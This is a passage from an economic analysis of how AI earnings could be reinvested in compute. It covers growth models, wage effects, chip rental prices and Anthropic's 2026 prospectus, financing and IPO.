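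The loop never starts if net value stays below the $20,000 per copy needed to replace worn-out machines. If net value is growing, a low start may only delay the loop. A system that nets $10,000 per copy and doubles its net value every year loses about 5% of its copies in the first year, returns to its starting number after 1.8 years, and reaches 1,000-fold growth after 5.8 years, almost three years sooner than system A. The improvement could come from public research, cheaper chips, or an investor who pays for development. If the company has to pay for it out of earnings, it may never reach the threshold.

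A percentage growth rate is also misleading when net value starts near zero. Suppose the work is worth $20,000 a year and costs $19,000 to run. If its value rises to $30,000, net value goes from $1,000 to $11,000, an elevenfold increase. Another $10,000 rise the next year would less than double it. Freelance projects moved from roughly zero net value to clearly positive in a few months of 2026, so a forecaster who calculated γ from those months would get an unrealistically high figure. It's safer to forecast the value of the work and the running cost separately and then subtract.

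At the other extreme, net value could be so high that its growth hardly matters. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* describes a world in which a cent's worth of electricity does intellectual work that would cost hundreds of dollars today. If a copy netted $1 million a year on $50,000 of hardware, its owner could afford to double the number of copies about every 26 days. The supply of chips would then limit how fast the number of copies grew, so 80,000 Hours expects a scramble to manufacture them.

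### Making copies or improving them

So far we have taken γ as given, but a company can choose how much to spend on raising it. Suppose the bookkeeping company has $50,000 to spend. It can buy one more copy, which nets $40,000 a year, or pay for research that makes every existing copy earn more.

With 100 copies, the research is the better investment if it raises net value by more than 1%. With 10,000 copies, a gain of 0.01% is enough, because the company pays for an improvement once and can use it in every copy. If there is only one copy, the research would have to double the AI's earnings, which helps to explain why Hall's lone AI accountant should keep working as an accountant.

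Hall's figure of 0.002% a year gives a rough idea of when the answer changes. If one copy spends a year on research instead of bookkeeping, the company loses $40,000, enough to buy 0.8 of a new copy. If the research makes every copy 0.002% more valuable, the company breaks even at 40,000 copies, since 40,000 × 0.00002 = 0.8. With fewer copies, it should keep them all on paid work.

The break-even point is higher for system A. A year's bookkeeping by one of its copies pays for two new ones, so the company needs 100,000 copies before research is worthwhile. A high wage-equivalent value therefore makes it profitable to keep selling for longer, but it also makes the company grow faster, and the second effect is larger here. Starting from 100 copies, A would reach its break-even point in 8.6 years. The bookkeeping company would take 30 years to reach its own break-even point if net value per copy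 stayed at $40,000.

These numbers come from a 2009 guess about human researchers, and today's systems could be far more or less productive. The calculation also ignores how long each investment lasts. A chip wears out, while an improvement can last for years or lose its value as soon as a competitor copies it. If another company sells the same improvement cheaply, buying it is better than doing the research or adding copies.

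The type of work matters too. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won an online chess game against more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Yudkowsky used the game to argue that adding minds is a poor substitute for better ones, but he later learned that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' discussions, which weakens the example considerably. AI systems would also have an advantage over those players, because they can copy a skill from one system to another.

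Bookkeeping, unlike chess, is easy to divide among copies of an AI system. Each firm's accounts are a separate job, so a thousand copies can do a thousand times as much work as one. Research problems are harder to divide. A company could therefore earn money by copying a system that still wasn't good enough to improve itself.

In practice, AI companies do some of each. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers, advancing the frontier and safety research, so using more for one leaves less for the others. Paid work can still improve AI systems indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which economic growth produces more data, which improves AI.

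A company that chooses to improve its system must also decide what kind of improvement to aim for. Ord's equation covers only gains in efficiency. He expects the best path to include gains in intelligence too, so he regards the equation as something of a lower bound on what could happen.

### When growth depends on size

The reinvestment model assumes that the thousandth copy adds as much to growth as the first. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses a more general equation for capital, K:

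yearly growth of K = r × K^ζ − δ × K − other costs.

If the exponent ζ is 1 and there are no other costs, this is the same as the reinvestment model, with r equal to s × v/k. If ζ is below 1, each addition to capital brings in less than the one before, which would happen if the price of AI work fell as copies multiplied. If ζ is above 1, each addition brings in more, perhaps because a larger company can pay for research that improves all its copies.

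In the bookkeeping company example, r is 0.4, δ is 0.2 and there are no other costs. If K starts at 1, it initially grows at 20% a year, whatever the exponent.

| Exponent | Growth after 5 years | Growth after about 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.5-fold | 58-fold |
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 1.1 | 3.0-fold | Infinite |

The exponent makes little difference over five years, so a forecaster could do well by estimating only the starting value, but over 35 years the outcome depends mainly on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.9, growth eventually stops at about 1,000 times the starting amount. It would be very hard to distinguish the three cases using only a few years of company accounts.

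A similar equation can describe AI that works directly on improving AI:

yearly increase in AI output = r × (AI output)^(1 + B).

If B is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that it accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date. Ord's equation for AI research has the same form when its exponent is above 1. The time until that date is

1 ÷ (B × r × starting output^B).

For illustration, let B be 0.5 and r be 3, and measure output in units of today's world economy. If AI output starts at 1, the equation gives a time of eight months. Doubling the starting output cuts this to 5.7 months, while doubling r instead cuts it to four. If AI output starts at a tenth of the world economy, the time is 25 months.

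The rate r matters more than the starting level in this model, but a higher level also means faster growth, because the percentage growth rate is r × output^B. Asking which matters more therefore makes less sense here than in the reinvestment model.

The equation also assumes that all of AI's output goes into improving it. If AI companies tried to spend a sum as large as the world economy, they would push up the prices of chips and other inputs and get much less for their money. More importantly, the equation applies only once AI can replace the people who improve it. Until then, progress depends on human effort and investment, and the value of AI's work can speed it up only indirectly, by attracting investment.

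Ability could also rise in jumps. Suppose a program searches for a better design for itself, and more compute lets it search further. It might find nothing for years and then find a design that is 16 times better. Most of its improvement would come from that jump, while earnings would add only slow, steady growth. Yudkowsky expected a pattern somewhat like this, in which a self-improving system either gets stuck or breaks through, and outcomes in between are unlikely.

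The level of earnings would still affect when the jump happened. If finding the better design takes ten times as much compute as the owner has now, system A's earnings pay for it in 2.9 years, while the bookkeeping company, growing at a steady 20%, would need 11.5 years. The jump also makes each machine the owner has bought by then equivalent to 16, so 100 machines become equivalent to 1,600, and 10,000 to 160,000.

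## What happens to the value when AI labour becomes plentiful

The $60,000 a bookkeeper earns depends on today's supply of bookkeepers. If a million AI copies joined them, clients would first buy the accounts they need most, then the ones they could manage without. Each extra copy would earn less than the one before, so multiplying $60,000 by a million greatly overestimates what the copies would earn in total.

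How far the value falls depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, the value of one copy's work is proportional to N^(−1/ε), where N is the number of copies. With ε = 2, four times as many copies halve the value of each copy's work. With ε = 1, they cut it to a quarter, so total spending on AI work doesn't change. If ε is below 1, sellers earn less in total when they supply more.

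### From exponential growth to a power law

Suppose AI supplies the whole market, hardware never wears out, and running costs fall in step with the value of the work, so that net value is also proportional to N^(−1/ε). The number of copies then grows at the rate

(s × v₀/k) × (N/N₀)^(−1/ε)

and adding up this growth from the start to year t gives

N/N₀ = (1 + (s × v₀/k) × t/ε)^ε.

This is a power law. The number of copies rises as a fixed power of time, and its percentage growth rate keeps shrinking. If s × v₀/k is 1, the results are:

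| ε | Years for the first doubling | Years to grow 1,000-fold | Years from 500-fold to 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 999 | 500 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 61 | 19 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 15 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Value never falls | 0.7 | 6.9 | 0.7 |

The first doubling is nearly the same in every row, so early results would tell a forecaster almost nothing about which row applies. (The exponent ζ from the capital equation is 1 − 1/ε here, so the earlier case of 0.9 is the row with ε = 10.)

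There is little evidence on ε. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives preliminary estimates of the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models, which are just above 1. At 1.1, growing 1,000-fold would take almost 600 years. But buyers usually respond more strongly after they have had time to reorganise their work around a cheaper input, so the long-run elasticity is probably higher. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses a calibrated model of the economy in which 10% more AI capital lowers the yearly earnings of each unit by about 4.7%, which corresponds to an ε of about 2. That figure comes from the model's assumptions, not from observed prices.

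### Small sellers and growing markets

None of this matters much to a company that supplies a tiny part of its market. Suppose there are a million human bookkeepers, ε is 2, and our company is the only seller of AI bookkeeping. Its running costs stay at $20,000 a copy this time, and its hardware wears out as before.

| Copies | Wage-equivalent value (w) | Yearly growth in copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $60,000 | 20% |
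| 10,000 | $59,700 | 20% |
| 100,000 | $57,200 | 17% |
| 1 million | $42,400 | 2% |
| 1.25 million | $40,000 | 0% |

The company can grow 1,000-fold at close to its original pace. Growth stops at 1.25 million copies, when total supply is 2.25 times its original level and each copy nets only $20,000. The company reinvests half of that, which is just enough to replace worn-out machines. If the human bookkeepers all moved to other jobs, the company could add another million copies before growth stopped. Rival companies' copies would count toward the same limit, so a forecaster has to include every company's copies.

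The market can also grow. If demand for bookkeeping rises by 30% a year for other reasons, the number of copies eventually rises by about 30% a year, whatever the starting wage. And if AI expands the whole economy in proportion to the number of copies, the value of each copy needn't fall. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants with the same mix of skills as the natives. Once businesses have built enough equipment for the larger workforce, pay returns to its old level.

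A falling value also changes whether the starting level or its growth matters more. γ is now the rate at which net value per dollar of hardware would rise if the number of copies stayed the same. In the long run, the number of copies grows at the rate ε × γ, regardless of the starting value. The next table gives the years needed to grow 1,000-fold when s × v₀/k is 1, γ is 0.1 and hardware doesn't wear out.

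| Case | Value doesn't fall with N | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5.3 | 19.6 |
| Twice the starting value | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Twice the growth rate | 4.3 | 12.9 |

Doubling the starting value helps far more than doubling the growth rate if extra copies don't lower the price, but slightly less if ε = 2. A forecaster who expects AI to flood its market should therefore put less effort into estimating today's wage and more into estimating how quickly chips and algorithms will improve.

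### Hanson's model: wages rise, then fall

In the models discussed so far, wages only fall. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers first raise human wages and later lower them.

Jobs in the model complement one another, so when computers do some of them well, the remaining human jobs become more valuable. Computers also replace people, but only where they are cheaper. While computers are expensive, machines as capable as people cost more than they could earn, so nobody builds any, and wages rise with output per person. But computer prices keep falling, and eventually a machine worker earns enough to repay its cost. Investors then buy machine workers until the return on them falls to the return on ordinary computers. After that, wages fall in step with computer prices, and in Hanson's example both halve every two years.

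Growth speeds up at the same time. The yearly growth rate is

The economy's growth rate is (technology growth + labour share × population growth + computer share × fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − other capital's share − computer share).

Hanson gives labour a share of 25%, computers 2% and other capital 50%. General technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5%, and a price that halves every two years falls at a continuous rate of about 34.7% a year. Before machine workers arrive, growth is

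(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.48 ≈ 4.3%.

Afterwards, labour's 25% belongs to something that investors can buy at falling prices, and growth is

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 45%.

In one model, the economy goes from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 18 months. The machine workforce grows even faster, by a factor of about 2.2 a year, so each worker earns less and less while total output rises rapidly.

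The money loop continues here even though the wage collapses, because hardware gets cheaper equally fast. In the symbols of the bookkeeping example, v and k both halve every two years, so v/k stays constant. A forecaster who looked only at w would predict an end to growth when it was in fact taking off.

The result is fairly robust to the objection that people will always want some things done by other people. If jobs only humans can do keep a 5% share, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise with output. The result is much more sensitive to how technology improves. When Hanson let technology improve with production experience, cutting labour's share from 25% to 24.1% shortened the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 24%, the growth rate rose without limit.

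The loop is too fast in the model because capital never wears out and investors can build and use any amount of it instantly. Hanson also cited a projection from historical growth rates that gave a median date of about 2025 for the switch to a doubling time of one or two years, but that date has passed without the switch.

### Wages set by the cost of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where wages end up once AI can do everything. Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of compute can replicate what a person does in any given kind of work, and that the total supply of compute grows without limit. The first assumption covers physical work and work with a human touch, such as therapy, which may need far more compute.

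Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, which likely includes producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. People can't keep doing any bottleneck task without AI, because the number of people is limited and the task would hold back the rest of the economy. AI therefore ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

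After that, an hour of human work is worth the compute it saves. If replicating it takes five chip-hours and a chip-hour produces $2 of output elsewhere, the worker earns $10 for that hour. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of replicating it, since otherwise somebody would automate it. Wages stay positive, and Restrepo expects them to be higher on average than before AI. But they stop rising with output, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

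Zhu's wage ceiling for tasks that AI can already do works the same way. It doubles if chip rents double, and halves if a better algorithm halves the compute needed.

Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* bases its hopeful case on the same mechanism. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals. Likewise, if chips are scarce and can earn $100 an hour designing drugs, it makes no sense to use them for a job that a person will do for $40 an hour. Human pay therefore stays high only while something limits the amount of AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of chips or restrictions on the land and energy that data centres use.

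The limit Restrepo describes is distant. The world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second at peak, and estimates for one human brain range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Matching eight billion brains would therefore take between 8,000 and 8 million times today's compute. If compute doubled every ten months, as Trammell and Korinek report for Nvidia's chips, it would reach that level in 11 to 19 years. Labour's share would approach zero only well after that. These estimates compare hardware, and efficient software could bring the date forward a lot.

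In Restrepo's limit, all bottleneck work is automated and only compute is scarce, so each additional chip adds as much output as the first. The reinvestment loop can then run indefinitely at a constant v/k. Whether the value of AI work falls depends on whether anything besides compute is scarce.

### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses AGI to mean AI that can replace people in every job. It argues that other things will then be scarce, which in the near term means factories, roads and railways. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American rail network would take an enormous planning effort. If AI workers multiply much faster than the equipment they use, each additional worker adds less output.

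In the production equation that Erdil and Besiroglu used, if the exponent on workers is 0.7, ten times as many workers with the same equipment halve the wage, and a thousand times as many cut it to an eighth. The wage falls to a tenth only when there are more than 2,000 times as many workers. The near-term danger therefore requires a huge increase in AI labour and very little new equipment, but AI workers would presumably spend some of their time building equipment. If workers and equipment grew at the same rate, the wage in this equation wouldn't change.

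Land and energy are different because no amount of investment creates more of them. Suppose land's share of income is 5%, roughly the upper limit Trammell and Korinek give for natural resources today. If workers and equipment both increase 1,000-fold, the wage falls by 29%, which a 41% rise in productivity would cancel. Cutting the wage to a twentieth would take a 10²⁶-fold increase in both. If the share stayed that small, land would not threaten wages for a very long time. But the share could rise as resources become harder to replace, and wages could then fall much sooner.

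Epoch AI expects innovation to support wages at first but not indefinitely, because technology can't improve forever. Even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would raise productivity by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence, since starvation reduces the number of workers. With AI, wages could fall to the cost of the energy a machine worker needs, which could be less than the cost of a person's food. Comparative advantage ensures that there is some job a person could usefully do, but that job may not pay enough to live on. Epoch AI puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These figures are guesses informed by the argument, not outputs of the equations, and they allow for regulation and for customers who prefer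 human workers.

#### Self-replicating machines

In their 2026 review in the *Annual Review of Economics*, Trammell and Korinek are confident that machines able to build more of themselves would speed up growth, but much less sure about wages. The effect on wages depends on how closely machines resemble workers and whether a natural resource limits production.

| Machines as substitutes for people | No scarce resource | Scarce resource, and progress improves only machines |
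|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Wages stagnate or keep their old slow growth | Wages fall towards zero |
| Close but imperfect | Wages rise quickly | Wages rise or fall |

Wages can fall even without a scarce resource. Suppose robots work in one sector and people with equipment work in another. When robots improve, investors move money from the equipment into robots until both earn the same return, which leaves people with less equipment to work with. If equipment has an exponent of one third in the human sector's production function, doubling the robots' productivity lowers wages by 29%, even though the economy as a whole is richer.

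If AI and human labour are imperfect substitutes, wages are a misleading measure of AI's value. As AI labour becomes plentiful, people become scarce relative to machines, so their wages rise, while each extra machine adds less than the one before. Paying people to do the AI's work would therefore cost more, even as each AI copy can earn less. A forecaster who updated w every year from wage statistics would mistakenly conclude that the loop was getting stronger.

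Growth can be fast even when a resource is scarce. If land is in fixed supply and earns 5% of income, long-run growth is 20 times the rate of technological progress, so progress of 1% a year would produce growth of 20% a year. If instead the labour supply is fixed and capital earns a third of income, growth is about 1.5 times the rate of progress.

Trammell and Korinek's argument also doesn't depend on a sudden breakthrough in AI. If machines that do all work can be built at some price, however high, and wages keep rising while that price stays the same, the machines will eventually be worth buying. Even then, demand for human labour may persist. Total spending on horses and sailboats has gone up and down since engines replaced them but hasn't approached zero, and people may likewise keep paying for human childcare, sport and religious services.

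### Who receives the value

When AI work is worth far more than it costs to produce, the difference goes to customers, AI companies or the owners of whatever is scarce. Economists call the owners' share a scarcity rent, a payment they get only because nobody can supply more of what they own.

Chips in fixed supply are lucrative only if customers keep wanting more AI output than the chips can produce. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, compared two simulated economies with a fixed stock of compute. In the first, customers wanted a fixed amount of AI output, and better technology let producers make it with the same compute and less of everything else. The rent on compute fell in proportion to spending on those other inputs, from 64 units to almost nothing. In the second, the stock of compute strictly limited output, customers wanted more than it could supply, and the rent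 rose from 446 to 607 units.

Song also found that automation raises the rent on land, or on anything else in fixed supply, only if people end up spending less in total on the automated good. That requires an elasticity below 1. At the estimated elasticity of just above 1 for language models, cheaper AI would slightly raise total spending on AI and leave a little less to spend on land.

#### The $250,000 chip

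The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026) that if an H100 could run a software engineer as good as a human one, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, because that is what engineers cost. He put this at 15 times the rental price at the time. Customers were paying $2.74 an hour in October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That is $24,000 a year if the chip runs continuously, and $250,000 is about ten times as much. Patel's figure is low in one respect, because a chip can work more than four times as many hours a year as an engineer.

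Dwarkesh himself raised the objection that ten million extra engineers might make each one worth less. He answered that economists generally find that skilled immigrants don't depress wages in the long run, and that the effect of AI could be similar. He also admitted that the shock might be too large and sudden for the comparison to hold. With ε = 2, quadrupling the supply of engineering would reduce $250,000 to $125,000, which is still five times the October rent.

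A reader of Dwarkesh's essay made the most damaging reply, pointing out that $250,000 is the value of the work, not the rent the chip will earn. If several companies can run equally good engineers, competition will leave most of the value with the customer, as in the $60 job. The reader compared this to Bitcoin mining. Adding machines doesn't raise total mining income, so each machine earns less until it barely covers its electricity and wear. Miners did well only when something kept new competitors out, and at times much of the profit went to the maker of the machines. Another reader noted that engineers' pay partly reflects the cost of living and limits on immigration, neither of which applies to a chip.

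Existing data support the distinction between value and price. On METR's software tasks, an hour of human work cost $143.61, and replacing it plausibly takes between half an hour and about eight hours of H100 time. An hour of chip time on this kind of work therefore replaces between $18 and $287 of human labour, which is at least 6 times the October rent. Either there isn't enough such work to fill every chip, or competition passes most of the value on to customers, or probably both.

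But the reader accepted that limits on chip supply could keep prices high, and the evidence from 2026 supports Dwarkesh on that point. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a rush for chips in the spring, with H100 rents up 40%. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, by the autumn rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year, although a chip that old should have been losing the last of its value. By late November a B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is about $83,000 a year, though a B200 is much more powerful than an H100.

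AI work can get cheaper even when compute rents rise, if each unit of compute does more work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much work. Rents would have to rise by roughly 77% to cancel that gain. H100 rents rose by less than half as much, but B200 and H200 rents rose by more.

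Dwarkesh expects the shortage to last for some years. By his breakdown, AI compute triples every year because better chips contribute a factor of 1.4, new factories a factor of 1.2, and the shift of production capacity from phones and other devices to AI a factor of 1.8. He expects little capacity to be left to shift by around the end of 2027, after which compute would grow by a factor of only about 1.7 a year. He still expects compute to become cheap eventually, once robots can build chip factories.

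### How dearer hardware slows the loop

A high wage-equivalent value does little for a company that has to hand it over to chip makers. One of Nvidia's workstation chips cost $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and is now listed at $16,000, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*, which blames strong demand and a shortage of memory. If the bookkeeping company's hardware price rose by the same 87%, from $50,000 to about $93,400, its growth would drop from 20% a year to

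0.5 × $40,000 ÷ $93,400 − 0.2 ≈ 1.4%.

The copies would do the same work for the same fees. Higher running costs have a similar effect. If power and checking cost $30,000 a copy instead of $20,000, growth falls from 20% to 10%, and at $40,000 growth stops.

Now give the company Dwarkesh's engineer. Each copy's work is worth $250,000 a year and costs $20,000 to run, so it nets $230,000. With hardware at $50,000, the number of copies would grow at a rate of 210% a year. Everyone else would want the same hardware, though, and if factories couldn't make more of it, buyers would bid up the price. With interest at 10% and wear at 20%, and no expectation of cheaper chips next year, they could pay up to

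$230,000 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) ≈ $767,000

before a bank deposit became the better investment. At that price v/k is 0.3. A company that reinvests half of its net value would shrink by 5% a year, and one that reinvests everything would grow by 10%, the same as money in the bank. If the work were worth $2.5 million a year, the chip price would rise with it and the growth rates would be the same.

Companies that bought chips before the price rose do better. A hundred machines bought for a total of $5 million would be worth about $77 million, and the owner could borrow against them. This gain in resources happens only once, and it goes to whoever held the chips, not whoever has the best AI.

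A company with better AI than its rivals can still outgrow them. If rival bidders' systems net $100,000 a year on the same hardware, the rivals will pay at most about $333,000 for it. The leader nets $230,000, so its v/k is 0.69. If it reinvests half of what it nets, it grows by about 15% a year, while rivals that reinvest the same share shrink. If the rivals catch up, the leader loses its advantage, even though the work is worth as much as before.

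## How fast AI companies can turn earnings into compute

The bookkeeping company buys hardware with what its copies earned the year before, whereas Anthropic orders hardware for customers it doesn't have yet. Anthropic disclosed the details in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before its initial public offering, and added its third-quarter results a week later.

To turn AI work into a new data centre, a company has to charge for the work, have money left after costs, raise outside money, order chips, and find a building with enough power to run them. The first two steps mostly reduce how much it can spend on the data centre, and the rest mostly take time.

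### From the value of the work to profit

Anthropic valued the world's knowledge work at more than $40 trillion a year. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* says the figure comes largely from data on wages and labour income, so it is close to what all the world's office workers earn in a year. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* notes that it isn't a sales forecast. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, or 0.17% of $40 trillion.

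Anthropic's share of the value Claude produced is higher than that percentage, because Claude did only part of the world's knowledge work. Customers paid about 17 cents for each dollar's worth of Claude's work if it did 1% of the total, or about 3 cents if it did 5%. A forecaster can't determine which is closer from Anthropic's revenue alone.

The next table combines figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*.

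| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Compute and infrastructure costs | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute cost per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentages. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

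Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute that it bought at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic said the short-notice compute cost significantly more than compute under long contracts. If the premium was 50%, for example, the same compute would have cost $3.3 billion under a long contract, and the saving alone would have turned the loss into a profit.

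Serving customers accounts for about a quarter of Anthropic's compute bill. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving them at $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, while all compute cost about 55 cents. Most of the rest went to research and training new models. In the terms of the bookkeeping example, Anthropic spends more compute on raising γ than on running copies. If it stopped this research and training, it would look far more profitable until it lost customers to a competitor with a better model.

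### Ordering compute before the revenue exists

Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). At the third quarter's growth rate, its revenue would be 4.6 to 10 times as high by the time the compute arrived. At 10% a quarter, it would be only 1.5 to 1.8 times as high. How much compute Anthropic should order therefore depends far more on its future growth, which it has to guess, than on its current revenue. It had ordered too little for the third quarter, so it paid extra for the $5.0 billion of short-term compute.

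By November, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, though the payments run until 2045. Its customers have committed to much less. In June, about $10.8 billion in revenue was still to come under existing contracts, and many customers can cut their usage or leave with little notice.

About $70 billion of the commitments fall due in the year to September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that revenue over the same year would be $82 billion if growth keeps slowing and $194 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace. The payments would take 85% of revenue in the first case and 36% in the second.

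Investors paid for part of Anthropic's compute in 2025, since the company spent $7.3 billion on compute and had only $4.6 billion in revenue, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue of $33.2 billion easily covered compute costs of about $19 billion.

Yet Anthropic raised far more money than it earned. *Anthropic IPO* (Waters, 2026), a hostile commentary, reports cash flows of $6.6 billion from operations and $110.7 billion from financing for those nine months. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held about $132 billion. This cash makes its long-term promises believable to the companies that have to build the data centres.

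### How a lease turns expected revenue into chips

In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American compute infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing the project. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

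The largest part pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for this one deal borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who can take the chips if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover much of any loss on $30 billion of the debt.

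Most of the debt that Broadcom guarantees pays 5.75% interest, and the debt it doesn't guarantee pays 8.5%. Lenders without the guarantee are also repaid last, so Epoch AI treats the 2.75-point gap as the most the guarantee could be worth to lenders. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres, and Google has promised some support if the tenant between the builders and Anthropic stops paying rent.

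At 6% interest, a five-year lease on $34.5 billion of chips costs about $8.2 billion a year if the chips are worth nothing at the end. At 8.5%, it costs $8.8 billion, only 7% more. A higher interest rate therefore slows a company much less than being unable to borrow.

By leasing hardware instead of buying it, the bookkeeping company could run about four times as many copies in its first year. The $2 million it can spend that year buys the hardware for 40 copies. On a five-year lease at 6%, the hardware for one copy costs about $11,900 a year, so the same $2 million covers the first year's rent for 168 copies. Each copy nets $40,000, which easily covers its rent after that.

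But suppose a price war cuts net value to $10,000 a copy. If the company had bought 40 copies, they would still bring in $400,000 a year. The 168 leased copies would lose more than $300,000 a year, and the company couldn't hand them back. Leases can let expected growth speed up the money loop before that growth appears in earnings, but they also make it much more expensive if growth falls short.

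Some of Anthropic's financing becomes more expensive if its revenue falls short. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of rent with notes that convert into shares. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes at 15% below the market price.

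### The autumn fall in AI shares

Investors became less willing to pay for future growth in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq index fell more than 11% between early October and 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after seeing its finances, according to Shetti and Basil's Reuters article *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*. The article also reports that record borrowing for data centres had forced technology companies to offer lenders better terms.

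Anthropic's share sale went ahead anyway and was the largest in history. The sale and a private placement together raised $107.3 billion, of which about $2 billion went to the founders for their own shares. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) lists several buyers in the private placement that also sell chips or compute, including Google, Broadcom and Nvidia. Less than a week after the sale, the shares closed below their offer price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*.

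So far, the fall has only made it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by selling shares. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, $107 billion is about 7% of the company, compared with a little over 5% at $2 trillion. Including credit lines, Anthropic now has roughly $250 billion available, three and a half times its commitments for the coming year.

Anthropic's suppliers are more exposed, because many of them have to borrow before they can build. About $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments can end early or depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, buildings or permits. Elon Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies with no substantial revenue outside AI data centres. Musk isn't neutral, since SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic, but Anthropic warns in its own filing that contracted capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive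 if suppliers lose their funding. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $214 billion after September 2027, so a credit squeeze now might not reduce the compute it receives for a year or more.

### How much of the wage bill would repay the build-out?

Mihir Kshirsagar, of Princeton University, worked out what AI would have to earn to pay for American data centres. He started from Goldman Sachs' estimate that US spending on them will reach $581 billion in 2026, with about 67% going on computing equipment, and assumed that spending then grows by 16% a year. Equipment bought between 2025 and 2030 would cost $2.88 trillion. Spread over the equipment's six-year life, that cost comes to $480 billion a year by 2030, not counting interest, profit or electricity.

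He compared this with three scenarios from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute.

| Scenario | AI's addition to US GDP in 2030 | Part that goes to owners of capital | $480 billion as a share of that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $540 billion | $416 billion | 115% |
| Substantial | $2.8 trillion | $2.54 trillion | 19% |
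| Extreme | $10.9 trillion | $10.9 trillion | 4% |

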